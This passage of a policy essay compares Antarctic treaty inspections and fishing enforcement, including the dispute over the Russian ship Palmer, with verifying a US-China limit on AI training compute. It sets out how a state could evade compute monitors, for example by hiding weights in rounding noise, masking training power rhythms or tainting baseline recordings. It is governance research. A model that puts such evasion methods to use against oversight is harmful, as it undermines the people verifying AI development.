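Other dishes download data from satellites or send them commands. A Chinese state aerospace company won a contract worth 43.95 million yuan (about $6.5 million) to build ground stations at Zhongshan, and Rappler noted that the Chinese announcement gave no technical details. CSIS warned in 2023 that a ground station at Qinling, the newer base on Inexpressible Island, might collect signals from Australia and New Zealand, and data from rockets launched in both countries. American inspectors found no violation at Qinling in 2020, but the base was still under construction, so their finding can't cover anything installed since. On a new visit, inspectors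 could establish which way a dish points and which frequencies its receivers cover, but not what the operators do in winter, after the inspectors have left.

The Royal Australian Navy's *Russia and China in Antarctica and the Southern Ocean* puts suspected dual-purpose activity first among the long-term problems with the two countries' policies. Western states have similar equipment. According to Wormdal in GPS World, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has used the satellite ground station at Norway's Troll station. Troll also has a terminal for Galileo, Europe's civilian navigation system (SatNews' *BT Takes Its Toll On The Troll In Antarctica* (2010)). Galileo includes an encrypted service for governments, so its corrections are no more purely scientific than those of China's BeiDou system. Norway, like China, regards its station as peaceful, and it has faced similar complaints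 about its dishes on Svalbard.

Some analysts quoted by VOA (2024), the American government's broadcaster, want more inspections to keep Antarctica free of military activity. More inspections would help find undeclared equipment, but the states have never agreed whether collecting data in Antarctica that an army uses elsewhere counts as a military measure. Inspectors can't settle that question by looking at an antenna. If such collection does count, several of the states are probably in violation. Otherwise, most of the complaints about dishes have no basis. The designers of an AI agreement can avoid this part of the problem by defining the forbidden use before inspections begin.

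### Russian seismic surveys

The treaty's environmental protocol bans any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Ships survey the rock under the seabed by towing air guns, which fire pulses of sound, and long cables of sensors, which record the echoes. Geologists use the results to work out how Antarctica separated from other continents, but an oil company would use them to decide where to drill.

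The Russian ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* has made such surveys for Rosgeo, a state-owned geological company. In 2020 Rosgeo said one survey was meant to assess the oil and gas potential of the Antarctic shelf, although Russia has assured the other treaty states that its surveys are scientific. The geographer Klaus Dodds told a British parliamentary committee in May 2024 that the work might amount to prospecting. Newspapers then reported that Russia had found 511 billion barrels of oil. Nobody has drilled for oil there, and the figure appears to be a Russian estimate of about 70 billion tonnes converted into barrels.

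Inspectors could do little about this dispute. The treaty lets them examine ships loading or unloading in Antarctica, but not ships surveying offshore. Even aboard, they would find the same air guns and cables that a university uses. The ship's tracks would be better evidence, because regional research can be done with a few widely spaced survey lines, while a company choosing a drilling site wants a dense grid.

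What a state does with its data also helps distinguish research from prospecting. In 1991 the treaty states agreed to put seismic data into a shared library within four years of collecting it and to open it to everyone after eight. A prospector would rather keep the results private. This test is imperfect because a state could share its data and still exploit it later. Any Consultative Party can ask for a review of the protocol from 2048, and OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China may turn to mineral extraction after that date. Still, asking for the product of the work is better than looking at the equipment, and most proposals for verifying AI workloads do something similar.

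### Training and serving on the same chips

Suppose an inspector from State A visits one of State B's data centres. The chips might be answering users' questions, training a model with half the agreed limit on total computation, or training one with twice the limit. The two training runs would be identical at any given moment, since they differ only in their totals.

Baker and colleagues divide verification at a known site into three checks: that the declared work ran as declared, that the rules allowed it, and that the chips did nothing else. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to be sufficient if the others failed. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). They group re-running samples of declared work with the sensors, but it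 helps to treat it separately because it checks something different.

All the technical methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could evade them by doing forbidden research on a secret cluster and then using the results in a large training run on its monitored chips. The paper therefore suggests reviewing monitored training runs for undeclared methods.

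### On-chip attestation

The most direct record would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log every workload and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Confidential Computing, a related feature, keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. Through a process called attestation, the two features could give A a signed certificate that a certain model came from certain code and data, without revealing the code or data to A. If B also could not skip or delete certificates, the log would show that the chips had done nothing else.

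But B owns the chips and can take them apart in private. Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false records. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers on small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own features and those of its competitor AMD. A government would have more money and time. Nobody can repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

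Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing the model or the questions. So attestation already protects commercial secrets quite well, but it probably wouldn't withstand a government that wanted to cheat.

### Network taps

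A second source is the data that passes through the cables linking a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway on these cables that would compute hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

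A would receive only the hashes, and B would have to keep the original data. A could later pick any hash and require B to send the data behind it to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the hash and came from B's declared work. The gateway would also overwrite the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and release messages on a fixed schedule so that B could not signal through their timing.

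The taps would give A a record of what went in and out, but would not stop B from training a model inside. Their purpose is to stop B from getting the finished weights out. They don't manage this completely. Two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding, and B could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each:

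200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate B could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that B controls every answer. Software that gives exactly the same answer each time would shrink the leak. B could also have someone carry a hard drive out of the building, so the design depends on guards and searches as well.

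Nobody has yet demonstrated the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months, which is cheap enough for a government interested in an agreement to fund several. Taps between the chips themselves would reveal much more, including the traffic of a training run. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment they sell bundled with the chips.

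### Re-running declared work

Logs and hashes don't prove that the declared work was real. B could invent a workload to account for the time its chips spent on something else.

A can test this by recomputing randomly chosen samples. For serving, B hands over a user's question and the model, and A checks that they produce the recorded answer. For training, B supplies copies of the model saved at intervals, and A checks that the declared code and data lead from one copy to the next. As with random checks of serial numbers, 3,200 checks give A a 96% chance of catching B if one record in a thousand is false. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so the method takes unusually little work at large sites.

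B might construct false saved copies that pass the test, and researchers have not yet found defences against every such forgery. Rounding causes trouble here too, because A has to accept small differences that B can exploit. Cankaya and colleagues report that serving is already exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model repeatable under looser conditions. Even a perfect match would show only that B did the work it declared, and would not rule out other work on the same chips.

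Re-running also requires B to expose its model to a computer that A trusts. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" in which A supplies and guards the computers, while B controls the room around them and lets out only a short verdict. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing of this kind would be hard to achieve.

### Power and other physical measurements

B controls the software on its chips, so it can falsify any reading the chips report about themselves. B would find it harder to falsify the readings of a meter that A owns and guards.

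Training has a different electrical pattern from serving. In each training step, a chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. Serving only runs the model forward. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because the chip draws less power while it is mostly waiting for memory.

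Gargiulo and Kulp next tried four ways of disguising training as serving. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The fourth updated only a small set of added weights and mixed the updates with ordinary serving. The software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. They then added a rule that looked for the dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. R Street's claim that compliance and cheating would look the same is therefore too strong, at least for a chip with a probe on it.

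Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closer to the conditions of an inspection. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 doing permitted work and had software flag anything different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared serving, usually in about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Across a site with 50,000 chips, that rate would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run would produce.

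The weak point was the recording of permitted work. Kimpson used 340 five-second windows to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to them made the software miss the best-hidden run entirely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A's staff would have to be present while B made the recording and occasionally test the monitor with disguised training of their own. The experiment was also limited to a single chip and a very small model.

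A meter for the whole building would be cheaper and less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and found that software could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

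An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best version of this hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but A would still have caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, the operator also needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data because nobody has published suitable measurements from a real data centre. Honest serving can also have a rhythm, for example when a site processes a large batch of documents, so an alarm would not prove that B was training.

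Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place. The energy used by one operation varies with the numbers that a chip is multiplying, their length and the chip's voltage, and B controls all of these. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the three researchers worked out how much hidden work a meter could fail to exclude. Let h be the share of a chip's capacity that B declares it is using. The hidden work must fit into the time that remains, and its energy must fit within A's uncertainty about the energy of the declared work:

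β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and γ × (1 − h)

Here β is the largest possible amount of hidden work as a share of the chip's declared capacity, h is the share of time the chip is declared busy, s reflects uncertainty about the energy per operation, b reflects uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how much faster the hidden work can run by using shorter numbers. For the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, measurements give s = 2.14, b = 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. B could declare that a chip was busy 42% of the time and run hidden work at double speed for the other 58%, and the meter's readings might still be consistent with that declaration.

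That is an upper bound, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. If A could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the bound fell to 0.059 at best. If that figure held for a site with 50,000 H100s, B could hide about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second there. At that rate, B would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four days but need more than a year to reach 10²⁶. Meters are therefore far better suited to checking a high limit on training than a low one.

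A building's power meter reveals little secret information. Fast probes near the chips are riskier, because researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct a model's structure and even its weights. B could reasonably insist that the readings stay in a sealed box on site and that the box send out only an alarm.

### Who builds the instruments

Every device in a data centre has to satisfy two governments that suspect each other. Government A fears that government B will tamper with the device, and B fears that A has hidden a microphone or a means of sabotage inside it. Both fears are reasonable. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique for verifying how a chip was made gives enough assurance against a capable adversary.

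Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, public design, and that B be allowed to scan the meters and take some of them apart. If A had modified 5% of several thousand meters, B would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one modified meter by dismantling 60 at random. B could also restrict what the meters can transmit. A would seal the working meters and check the seals on later visits.

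Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. A passive glass splitter divides the light in the cable, so each side can read the same signal with its own equipment. B computes the hashes itself and confirms that A's device sends only those hashes home. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result. This is the most promising answer so far to the distrust of hardware, because a splitter has no software to corrupt and inspectors can understand what it does.

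### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Staff can reveal things that meters can't detect, such as a second site or an order to falsify the logs. Public contributor lists named 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models, and keeping that many people quiet is hard. A could interview staff and compare their accounts, or offer rewards and protection to anyone who reports a violation.

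These methods need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available of the six layers. It is unclear how well they would work. B could limit the secret to a small, carefully watched group, which could shrink as AI does more of the engineering. Whistleblowers would also have little reason to trust a promise of protection from the government that is cheating. Regular private meetings between inspectors and large numbers of staff would help, because meeting an inspector would not then identify anyone as an informer. To protect trade secrets, A and B could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions, such as whether anyone has run work that is missing from the logs.

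National intelligence agencies don't need B's consent. But A may be unable to show other states what its agents found without exposing those agents, and a state accused on secret evidence can deny the charge.

### B's data centre for users

Suppose B declares that one of its data centres, with 50,000 H100s, is used only to answer users' questions with a single finished model. The methods above would give A several kinds of evidence about whether that is true.

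| Evidence | What would support B's declaration | What would contradict it or need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Cables between chips | Fast links only within small groups | Fast links joining thousands of chips |
| Hashes of outside traffic | Answers leave in step with users' requests | Busy chips but few answers, or large unexplained files |
| Re-run samples | The declared model gives the recorded answers | A different or changing model gave them |
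| Building's power | Use follows demand, with no steady rhythm | A rhythm of about one cycle a second for hours |
| Current at sampled chips | It matches recordings that A witnessed | Many chips depart from the recordings together |
| Staff | Separate accounts agree with the logs | A technician describes work that the logs omit |

A would begin by adding up the declared work. Suppose the building sends out 100 million tokens a second, or 2,000 per chip, and the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. A model performs roughly two operations per weight per token, so serving users takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, out of the 5 × 10¹⁹ the chips could perform. The other 60% of their capacity may well be idle for legitimate reasons, because chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But if B used all of it for training, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about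 nine hours. That leaves far too much room for cheating, so A needs the other evidence as well.

The cables are the most useful item in the table because an inspector can see them. Chips training a large model must exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can serve users with almost no connection to other groups. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that each group can send and receive text but not the data that training requires. B's site would be divided into about 390 groups. Under the assumptions used for the earlier table of chip numbers, one group working alone would need three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 25 years to reach 10²⁶.

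This approach turns a rule about use back into a rule about equipment. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train across slow connections, so A and B would have to lower the permitted speed as those methods improved.

B could pass nearly every test while using a serving site to help a training run elsewhere. Reinforcement learning needs a model to produce many answers, which is also what a model does in ordinary serving, so the site's cables, power and current would all look normal. If B kept replacing the model with newer versions, re-running samples would reveal it, because the answers would no longer match the declared model's. If B kept the model fixed and collected its answers to train another, A would have to find out who the supposed users were.

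### Can physical access replace immature tools?

Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the best technical methods are not ready, but argue that wider access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. If they are right, A and B could sign an agreement soon and improve the technology later.

The argument works well for finding and counting chips. Inspectors can visit a building, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, whereas chips would need better security than they have now to report their own location reliably. The argument also works for the limits on cables, which require access to the building but not to anyone's code. Access makes the other tools more trustworthy too, since someone has to guard the meters and witness the recordings of permitted work.

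An inspector who spends a month in the hall instead of a morning will learn little more about what the chips are computing. A could demand to read the code and watch the engineers' screens, but B would lose the secrets it most wants to protect, and its engineers would still control what the screens displayed. Antarctic observers already have complete freedom of access, but the arguments about dishes continue. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research. They estimate that one of the quicker options, a secure processor that could attach to existing chips, could probably be designed and tested in less than two years.

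Until then, A and B would do best to separate the two uses physically. Some sites would serve users and have slow connections between small groups of chips. Others could train models under much closer watch, with inspectors always present. Companies would dislike this because they now move chips between training and serving as demand changes. B could no longer do that without rewiring a building in front of A's inspectors.

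## Acting on what inspectors find

The Antarctic Treaty requires states to admit observers, but not to fix the problems observers find, or even to reply. The separate agreement on fishing in the Southern Ocean has penalties, but a state can veto those against its own ships. An AI agreement could have excellent meters and inspectors and still fail if states don't act on the findings.

### The 2014 dispute over follow-up

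At the treaty's annual meeting in Brasilia in 2014, nine states led by Britain presented a summary of ten years of inspections. In that time, inspectors from 15 countries had visited more than 50 stations, ten ships, and some historic sites and protected areas. The recommendations were hardly radical, according to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*. They included installing fire alarms, managing waste water better, and sharing internet bandwidth and power supplies.

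Nearly all the proposed actions failed after a long discussion. The paper implied that states should report back to the meeting on how they had dealt with criticism of their stations. Some governments objected that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty and make the inspectors' advice more than advisory. The meeting agreed on little more than having the secretariat archive inspection reports so that people could search them by station.

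The editorial calls the objection legalistic, but the objectors had read the treaty correctly. It lets observers inspect a station but gives no one the right to instruct its owner. Governments that won't respond to findings about their fire alarms are unlikely to volunteer, years after signing an AI agreement, to account for an unexplained training run. The agreement therefore has to include a duty to reply from the start, while each side still wants the other's signature.

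### The *Palmer*

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its members, 26 states and the European Union, decide by consensus. Each year they can add ships to a list of vessels that have fished illegally. *Conservation Measure 10-06 (2016)* requires members to refuse a listed ship fishing licences, keep it out of their ports except in emergencies, and ban trade in its toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish.

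On 19 January 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft found a Russian ship, the *Palmer*, in a part of the Ross Sea region closed to fishing. The ship's satellite tracking system gave its position as nearly 800 nautical miles away. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020), New Zealand said the ship was moving slowly over a productive fishing ground with some of its gear deployed. New Zealand concluded that the *Palmer* had falsified its tracking data and its notices of entering and leaving the area, and proposed listing it.

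Russia replied in June that the tracking data were genuine and that reports from scientific observers confirmed them. It had also inspected the ship in Busan, South Korea, and found no violation. Russia then challenged the photographs, saying the files showed traces of changes made on 20 January, the day after the flight, that could not be explained by copying the files from a camera to a computer. New Zealand answered that its cameras embed the time and position automatically, and that it had sent Russia the full-resolution images. Russia also argued that CCAMLR's inspection rules do not cover aerial patrols, and that the photographs did not show what those rules define as fishing.

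China thanked New Zealand for its efforts but agreed that CCAMLR had no procedure for surveillance from the air. This was a fair point, since the rules mention surveillance without prescribing how to do it, but it doesn't explain where the ship was. Russia said the *Palmer* had left the area after New Zealand contacted it on 4 February, but the ship had reported its own exit on 23 January, and public data showed it in Fiji on 5 February. The rules called for verifiable tracking data by 1 September. Russia maintained it had supplied the data, while many other members said they were still waiting for it. An association of toothfish companies offered to ask crews whether they had seen or heard the *Palmer* near its reported track, which would have been an easy independent test.

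The members failed to reach consensus, so the *Palmer* stayed off the list. New Zealand blamed Russia for blocking the listing, and Britain recalled that Russia had also kept another Russian ship off the list in 2006. At the same meeting, the members listed the *Nika*, a Panamanian ship that Panama itself had proposed.

Several governments then tried to keep the *Palmer* out of the next fishing season. The United States suggested that Russia send a different vessel, or at least let the secretariat release the ship's positions to any member that asked. Russia refused to withdraw the ship. It had a strong bargaining position because it could have vetoed the opening of the fisheries near the Ross Sea for everybody, as Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* points out. The members opened the fisheries and agreed to set up an online group to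 exchange evidence, and Russia promised a report for the following year.

Nobody had set up the group by October 2021, according to the Delegation of New Zealand's *Summary of information regarding the activities of the Russian-flagged fishing vessel Palmer*. The commission had not received an official report on the ship either, according to ASOC (2022), a coalition of environmental groups. CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance (SCIC)* (2021) records that New Zealand and the United States were still asking for tracking data, catch data and observers' reports, while Russia was still asking for original photographs that New Zealand said it had already sent. The committee also could not agree on a survey of ships' tracking equipment.

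Two other cases in the same report went differently. The committee agreed to list a South African ship, the *El Shaddai*, for fishing in 2015 and 2016. South Africa could have blocked the listing but didn't, even though it had not finished its own criminal investigation. In January 2021, a New Zealand aircraft photographed a Korean ship, the *Greenstar*, with its deck markings hidden under fishing gear. Korea accepted the evidence, had the company warned, and replied within seven weeks of receiving the pictures. The company installed a camera on deck to prevent a repeat. Korea had little reason to dispute the evidence because the offence was trivial, but New Zealand's photographs were good enough when the state responsible for the ship was willing to look at them.

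### Ways around the veto

An independent court might have settled the argument over the *Palmer*, but CCAMLR members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if all the parties to the dispute consent. According to Dialogue Earth, this option covers disputes about the convention itself but not about the fishing rules made under it. An expert panel set up in 2008 suggested including those rules, but the members did not adopt the change. The Antarctic Treaty also requires the consent of every party to a dispute before it goes to the Court, so under either agreement an accused state can block referral to the Court as well as a penalty.

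Other governments can still act on their own. US Customs and Border Protection told importers they could not bring in toothfish the *Palmer* caught between 1 December 2019 and 23 January 2020 (*Notice of Foreign Fishing Vessels presumed to have engaged in IUU fishing*; IUU means illegal, unreported and unregulated). The ban covered only one country's market and less than two months' catch, but Russia could not veto it. According to Dialogue Earth, the European Union once used similar pressure to make South Korea change its policy on distant-water fishing.

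The closest AI equivalent is the supply of chips. A state whose companies make advanced chips, or the machines for making them, could stop deliveries to a violator without anyone's permission. The threat works only while there are deliveries to stop. The United States already restricts the chips that China can buy, so it has less to withhold and might have to restore some trade before it could credibly threaten to end it.

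CCAMLR does have one rule that takes away a member's veto, which applies when the member falls too far behind on its budget contributions. Brazil was more than two years behind in 2020, and CCAMLR recorded that it could join the discussions but could not block a consensus of the others. The same happened in 2021. However, a member keeps its veto when the decision concerns its own ship's alleged illegal fishing. The founders could have included a rule against this when they negotiated the convention, but now any member can block one.

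### Deadlocks and defaults

The consensus rule applies to catch limits as well as to the list of illegal ships. In 2021 Russia blocked the catch limit for toothfish around South Georgia, a British-held island group that Argentina claims. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Fortieth Meeting of the Commission* (2021), this was the first time anyone had blocked the limit for an established fishery, and Britain said that all the other scientists had rejected Russia's arguments. Britain announced that it would consider how to protect its interests. Argentina replied that any unilateral British measures there would be illegal, which revived the two countries' dispute over sovereignty.

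Members also failed to adopt the annual compliance report in both 2020 and 2021. Compliance was mostly good, with rates above 92% in most of the 2021 assessments. Members largely agreed about overall compliance, but the report needs every member's approval, including that of members criticised in it.

Two rules limited the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, in the main fishing grounds. One capped the catch at 620,000 tonnes a year and had no end date. The other, which needed regular renewal, spread the catch between areas so that the fleet would not take too much from one feeding ground. In 2021 the members extended the second rule for a year, but in 2024 they could not agree to renew it and it lapsed.

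The krill catch ceiling still applies. The fleet reached it on 12 August 2026, and the fishery closed more than three months early for the second year running (Walters, 2026, *The krill crisis*). China and Norway want a new system that would allow larger catches and also create a protected area (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*). Raising the ceiling also requires consensus, and the members' talks ended on 30 October without revised krill rules or new protected areas (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*).

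So the need for consensus ended one conservation rule and preserved the other. Under a consensus rule, the default applies whenever the parties fail to agree, so drafters have to choose it carefully. A limit on AI training, and the inspections that go with it, should continue until all the parties agree to change them. But in Scher and colleagues' draft, emergency changes to the thresholds lapse unless approved, so a tighter limit could disappear as the krill rule did.

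Waters in the Southern Ocean are unprotected by default. CCAMLR's members promised a network of protected areas in 2009 and have created two (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). China and Russia have blocked most of the proposals for some 15 years, although China now seems to want an area of its own (Walters, 2026, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*). The three pending requests for a vote under the Antarctic Treaty also stayed unresolved at Hiroshima in May 2026, because granting them requires consensus.

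### The case for weak enforcement

This record is better than it looks if the main purpose of the polar agreements is to prevent military conflict. There seems to be no published case of inspectors finding a military violation in Antarctica, so the treaty may not have needed strong enforcement. Without such a case, though, nobody knows how the parties would respond if inspectors found a hidden weapon.

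Publicity can also have some effect without a formal penalty. The inspections on Inexpressible Island in 2020 may have hurried China into completing its environmental evaluation of the station there the next year, though China might have finished it anyway. China also gave up little by finishing the evaluation, whereas a government that had trained a forbidden model would have to give up something it valued.

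The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps rivals in the treaty system. Russia and China would probably have been less willing to stay if other members could outvote them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some delegates at Antarctic meetings condemned the invasion and walked out when Russia replied. The Lowy Institute argues that such disputes, and the stalemate over protected areas, are examples of conflict being managed within the system, and that states can use the meetings to avoid more harmful conflict. It recommends a regular programme of inspections and more joint inspections to build confidence.

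An AI limit, however, needs more than keeping every party in the agreement. Unlike a deadlock over krill, which hurts both sides, a deadlock over a training run benefits the side that has already finished it. If B trains a forbidden model and then vetoes the finding, A keeps restraining its own developers while B gains from the violation. A might have been better off if B had openly left the agreement.

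### Who judges the evidence

In the dispute over the *Palmer*, Russia said that a decision required "neutral evidence" and that New Zealand, as the accuser, could not supply it. Between A and B, nearly all the evidence would come from the accuser or the accused. They can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which instruments they will accept evidence from, and by using instruments that both sides can read directly, such as the glass splitter in the network gateway.

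Hashes would help with photographs and other files. If the New Zealand crew had sent the secretariat a hash of each picture before landing on 20 January, anyone could later have checked the file against its hash to see whether somebody had edited it since. The hash couldn't prove that the camera's clock and position were right, but it would have answered one of Russia's main objections.

The next choice is whether the accused may vote. CCAMLR could exclude the accused and let the other members decide. If A and B did the same, the accuser would decide alone, so they would need outsiders. They could use a panel of five engineers, with two chosen by each government and one from a third country whom both accept. A majority would decide, so neither government could block a finding by itself.

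Under a useful World Trade Organization rule, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But a losing state can stall a ruling by appealing, because the United States blocked new judges for the appeals body, which has had too few to hear cases since late 2019. A and B should therefore name the panel and its substitutes when they sign, and keep each member in post until a successor takes over.

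Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to let a foreign engineer decide whether it has cheated. They might accept a weaker version, in which the panel's finding releases the other side from the limit, or allows it to choose a response from an agreed list, without requiring the accused to do anything. The accused would keep its sovereignty but could no longer hold its rival to an agreement that it was breaking itself.

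Deadlines also need a set consequence for states that miss them. CCAMLR's rule required Russia to supply tracking data by 1 September, but a state that missed the date could still vote on its own case in October. An AI agreement should treat failure to answer on time as failure to explain the evidence. This would be harsh on a government whose staff were just slow, so the first consequence should be mild, such as an immediate inspection.

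### Two proposals for triggers and responses

The Alva Myrdal Centre's proposal focuses on how an inspection starts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have a monitoring network collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit a site when the network showed an anomaly or a member requested an inspection, and would also make routine visits to the most important sites.

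Automatic triggers would help when nobody dares to accuse a great power. In the *Palmer* case, however, New Zealand, a small state, openly accused Russia and had photographs to support the charge. The process failed later, when the members had to decide, and an automatic trigger would have brought the case before the same members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work and do not specify who would rule on an inspector's findings or what would follow.

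The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stronger on consequences. Under its presumption about anyone who exceeds a training limit, the accused can't escape by disputing its motives, and the draft lists sabotage and military force as possible responses to an attempt to build superintelligence. But either the United States or China could veto any response that needed the executive council's approval. The other would then have to do nothing or act alone, possibly by force, against a nuclear power.

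The two proposals would work better together, with automatic triggers at the start, agreed consequences at the end, and several modest responses in between that a government could take without starting a war. CCAMLR grades violations by seriousness, and its 2020 meeting showed why the grades need clear definitions. Because of the pandemic, two Australian ships had fished with one scientific observer instead of the required two. Australia reported this and accepted the third level of non-compliance. Russia suggested listing the ships as illegal and complained of double standards when others disagreed. The two sides' cases were not equivalent, but members were arguing about what counted as illegal fishing when each side already had a ship to defend.

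### A and B: from an alarm to a response

Suppose B has declared that one of its data centres is for serving users, but the power meter outside records a pattern typical of a training run. The building has 50,000 H100s. On the earlier assumptions for 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days.

A single alarm should not be enough to start a dispute. In the simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, software raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. B's 40 sites have 11,520 such periods a day between them, which would mean about 115 false alarms. If the trigger required three alarms in a row, and the false ones were independent, the number would fall to:

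11,520 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.012 a day, or about four a year

In practice, false alarms would not be independent, because a legitimate batch job with a steady rhythm could set off many in a row. B could also disguise a training run so that it seldom set off three in a row. A would need a second, slower trigger that counted alarms over a day or a week.

When the trigger goes off, the meter alerts both governments at the same time. B then has one hour to show what the chips are doing, for instance by letting A re-run a sample of the declared work. If B doesn't, it must pause the chips. At about $2 per H100-hour, pausing the whole building for an hour would cost B about $100,000, so four false alarms a year would be tolerable.

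Inspectors who already have visas enter within a day. They check the cables between groups of chips and compare the current with the recordings of permitted work that A witnessed. By the end of the third day the panel has to choose between three findings:

- B has explained the alarm. The chips go back to work, and both sides keep the data so that the software can recognise this kind of job next time.
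- B has not explained it, perhaps because some logs are missing. The site reopens only with inspectors permanently present.
- B exceeded the limit. A may choose a response from the agreed list, such as having some of B's chips sealed in storage, stopping chip deliveries, or raising its own limit by the same amount.

Ordering B to delete the model would be nearly useless by itself, because A could never be sure that B had not kept a copy. Nobody can reliably confiscate a set of weights the way a port official can confiscate illegally caught toothfish. How fast A and B respond therefore matters more than how heavy the penalty is, and the polar timetables are far too slow.

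| From the first evidence to | Time | What 50,000 chips could compute meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| B's pause | 1 hour | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The panel's finding | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Discussion of the American inspection of January 2026 at Hiroshima | About 4 months | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The failed attempt to list the *Palmer* | 285 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, B would be only 13% of the way to the limit after three days, even if it never paused. But B would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP long before the inspectors arrived, so the agreement would depend entirely on B obeying the one-hour pause. A and B could make the pause more reliable by installing a power cut-off that both control, but B would worry that A might use it to shut down a working data centre during a crisis.

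### Withdrawal

A state that expects an adverse finding may prefer to leave the agreement. The Antarctic Treaty makes leaving slow. A state can give notice of withdrawal only if a review conference has approved changes to the treaty that then fail to come into force within two years, and the withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice. This delay is useful in Antarctica because a military base there would take years to build.

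B already has its data centres. If it could link all 2 million of its declared chips, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP about 14 hours after the agreement stopped applying to it. A therefore has to respond to B's departure during the notice period, for example by bargaining or preparing its own developers to resume. The agreement should keep inspections, meters and open cases running until the last day, and the notice period should be at least as long as A would need to get ready.

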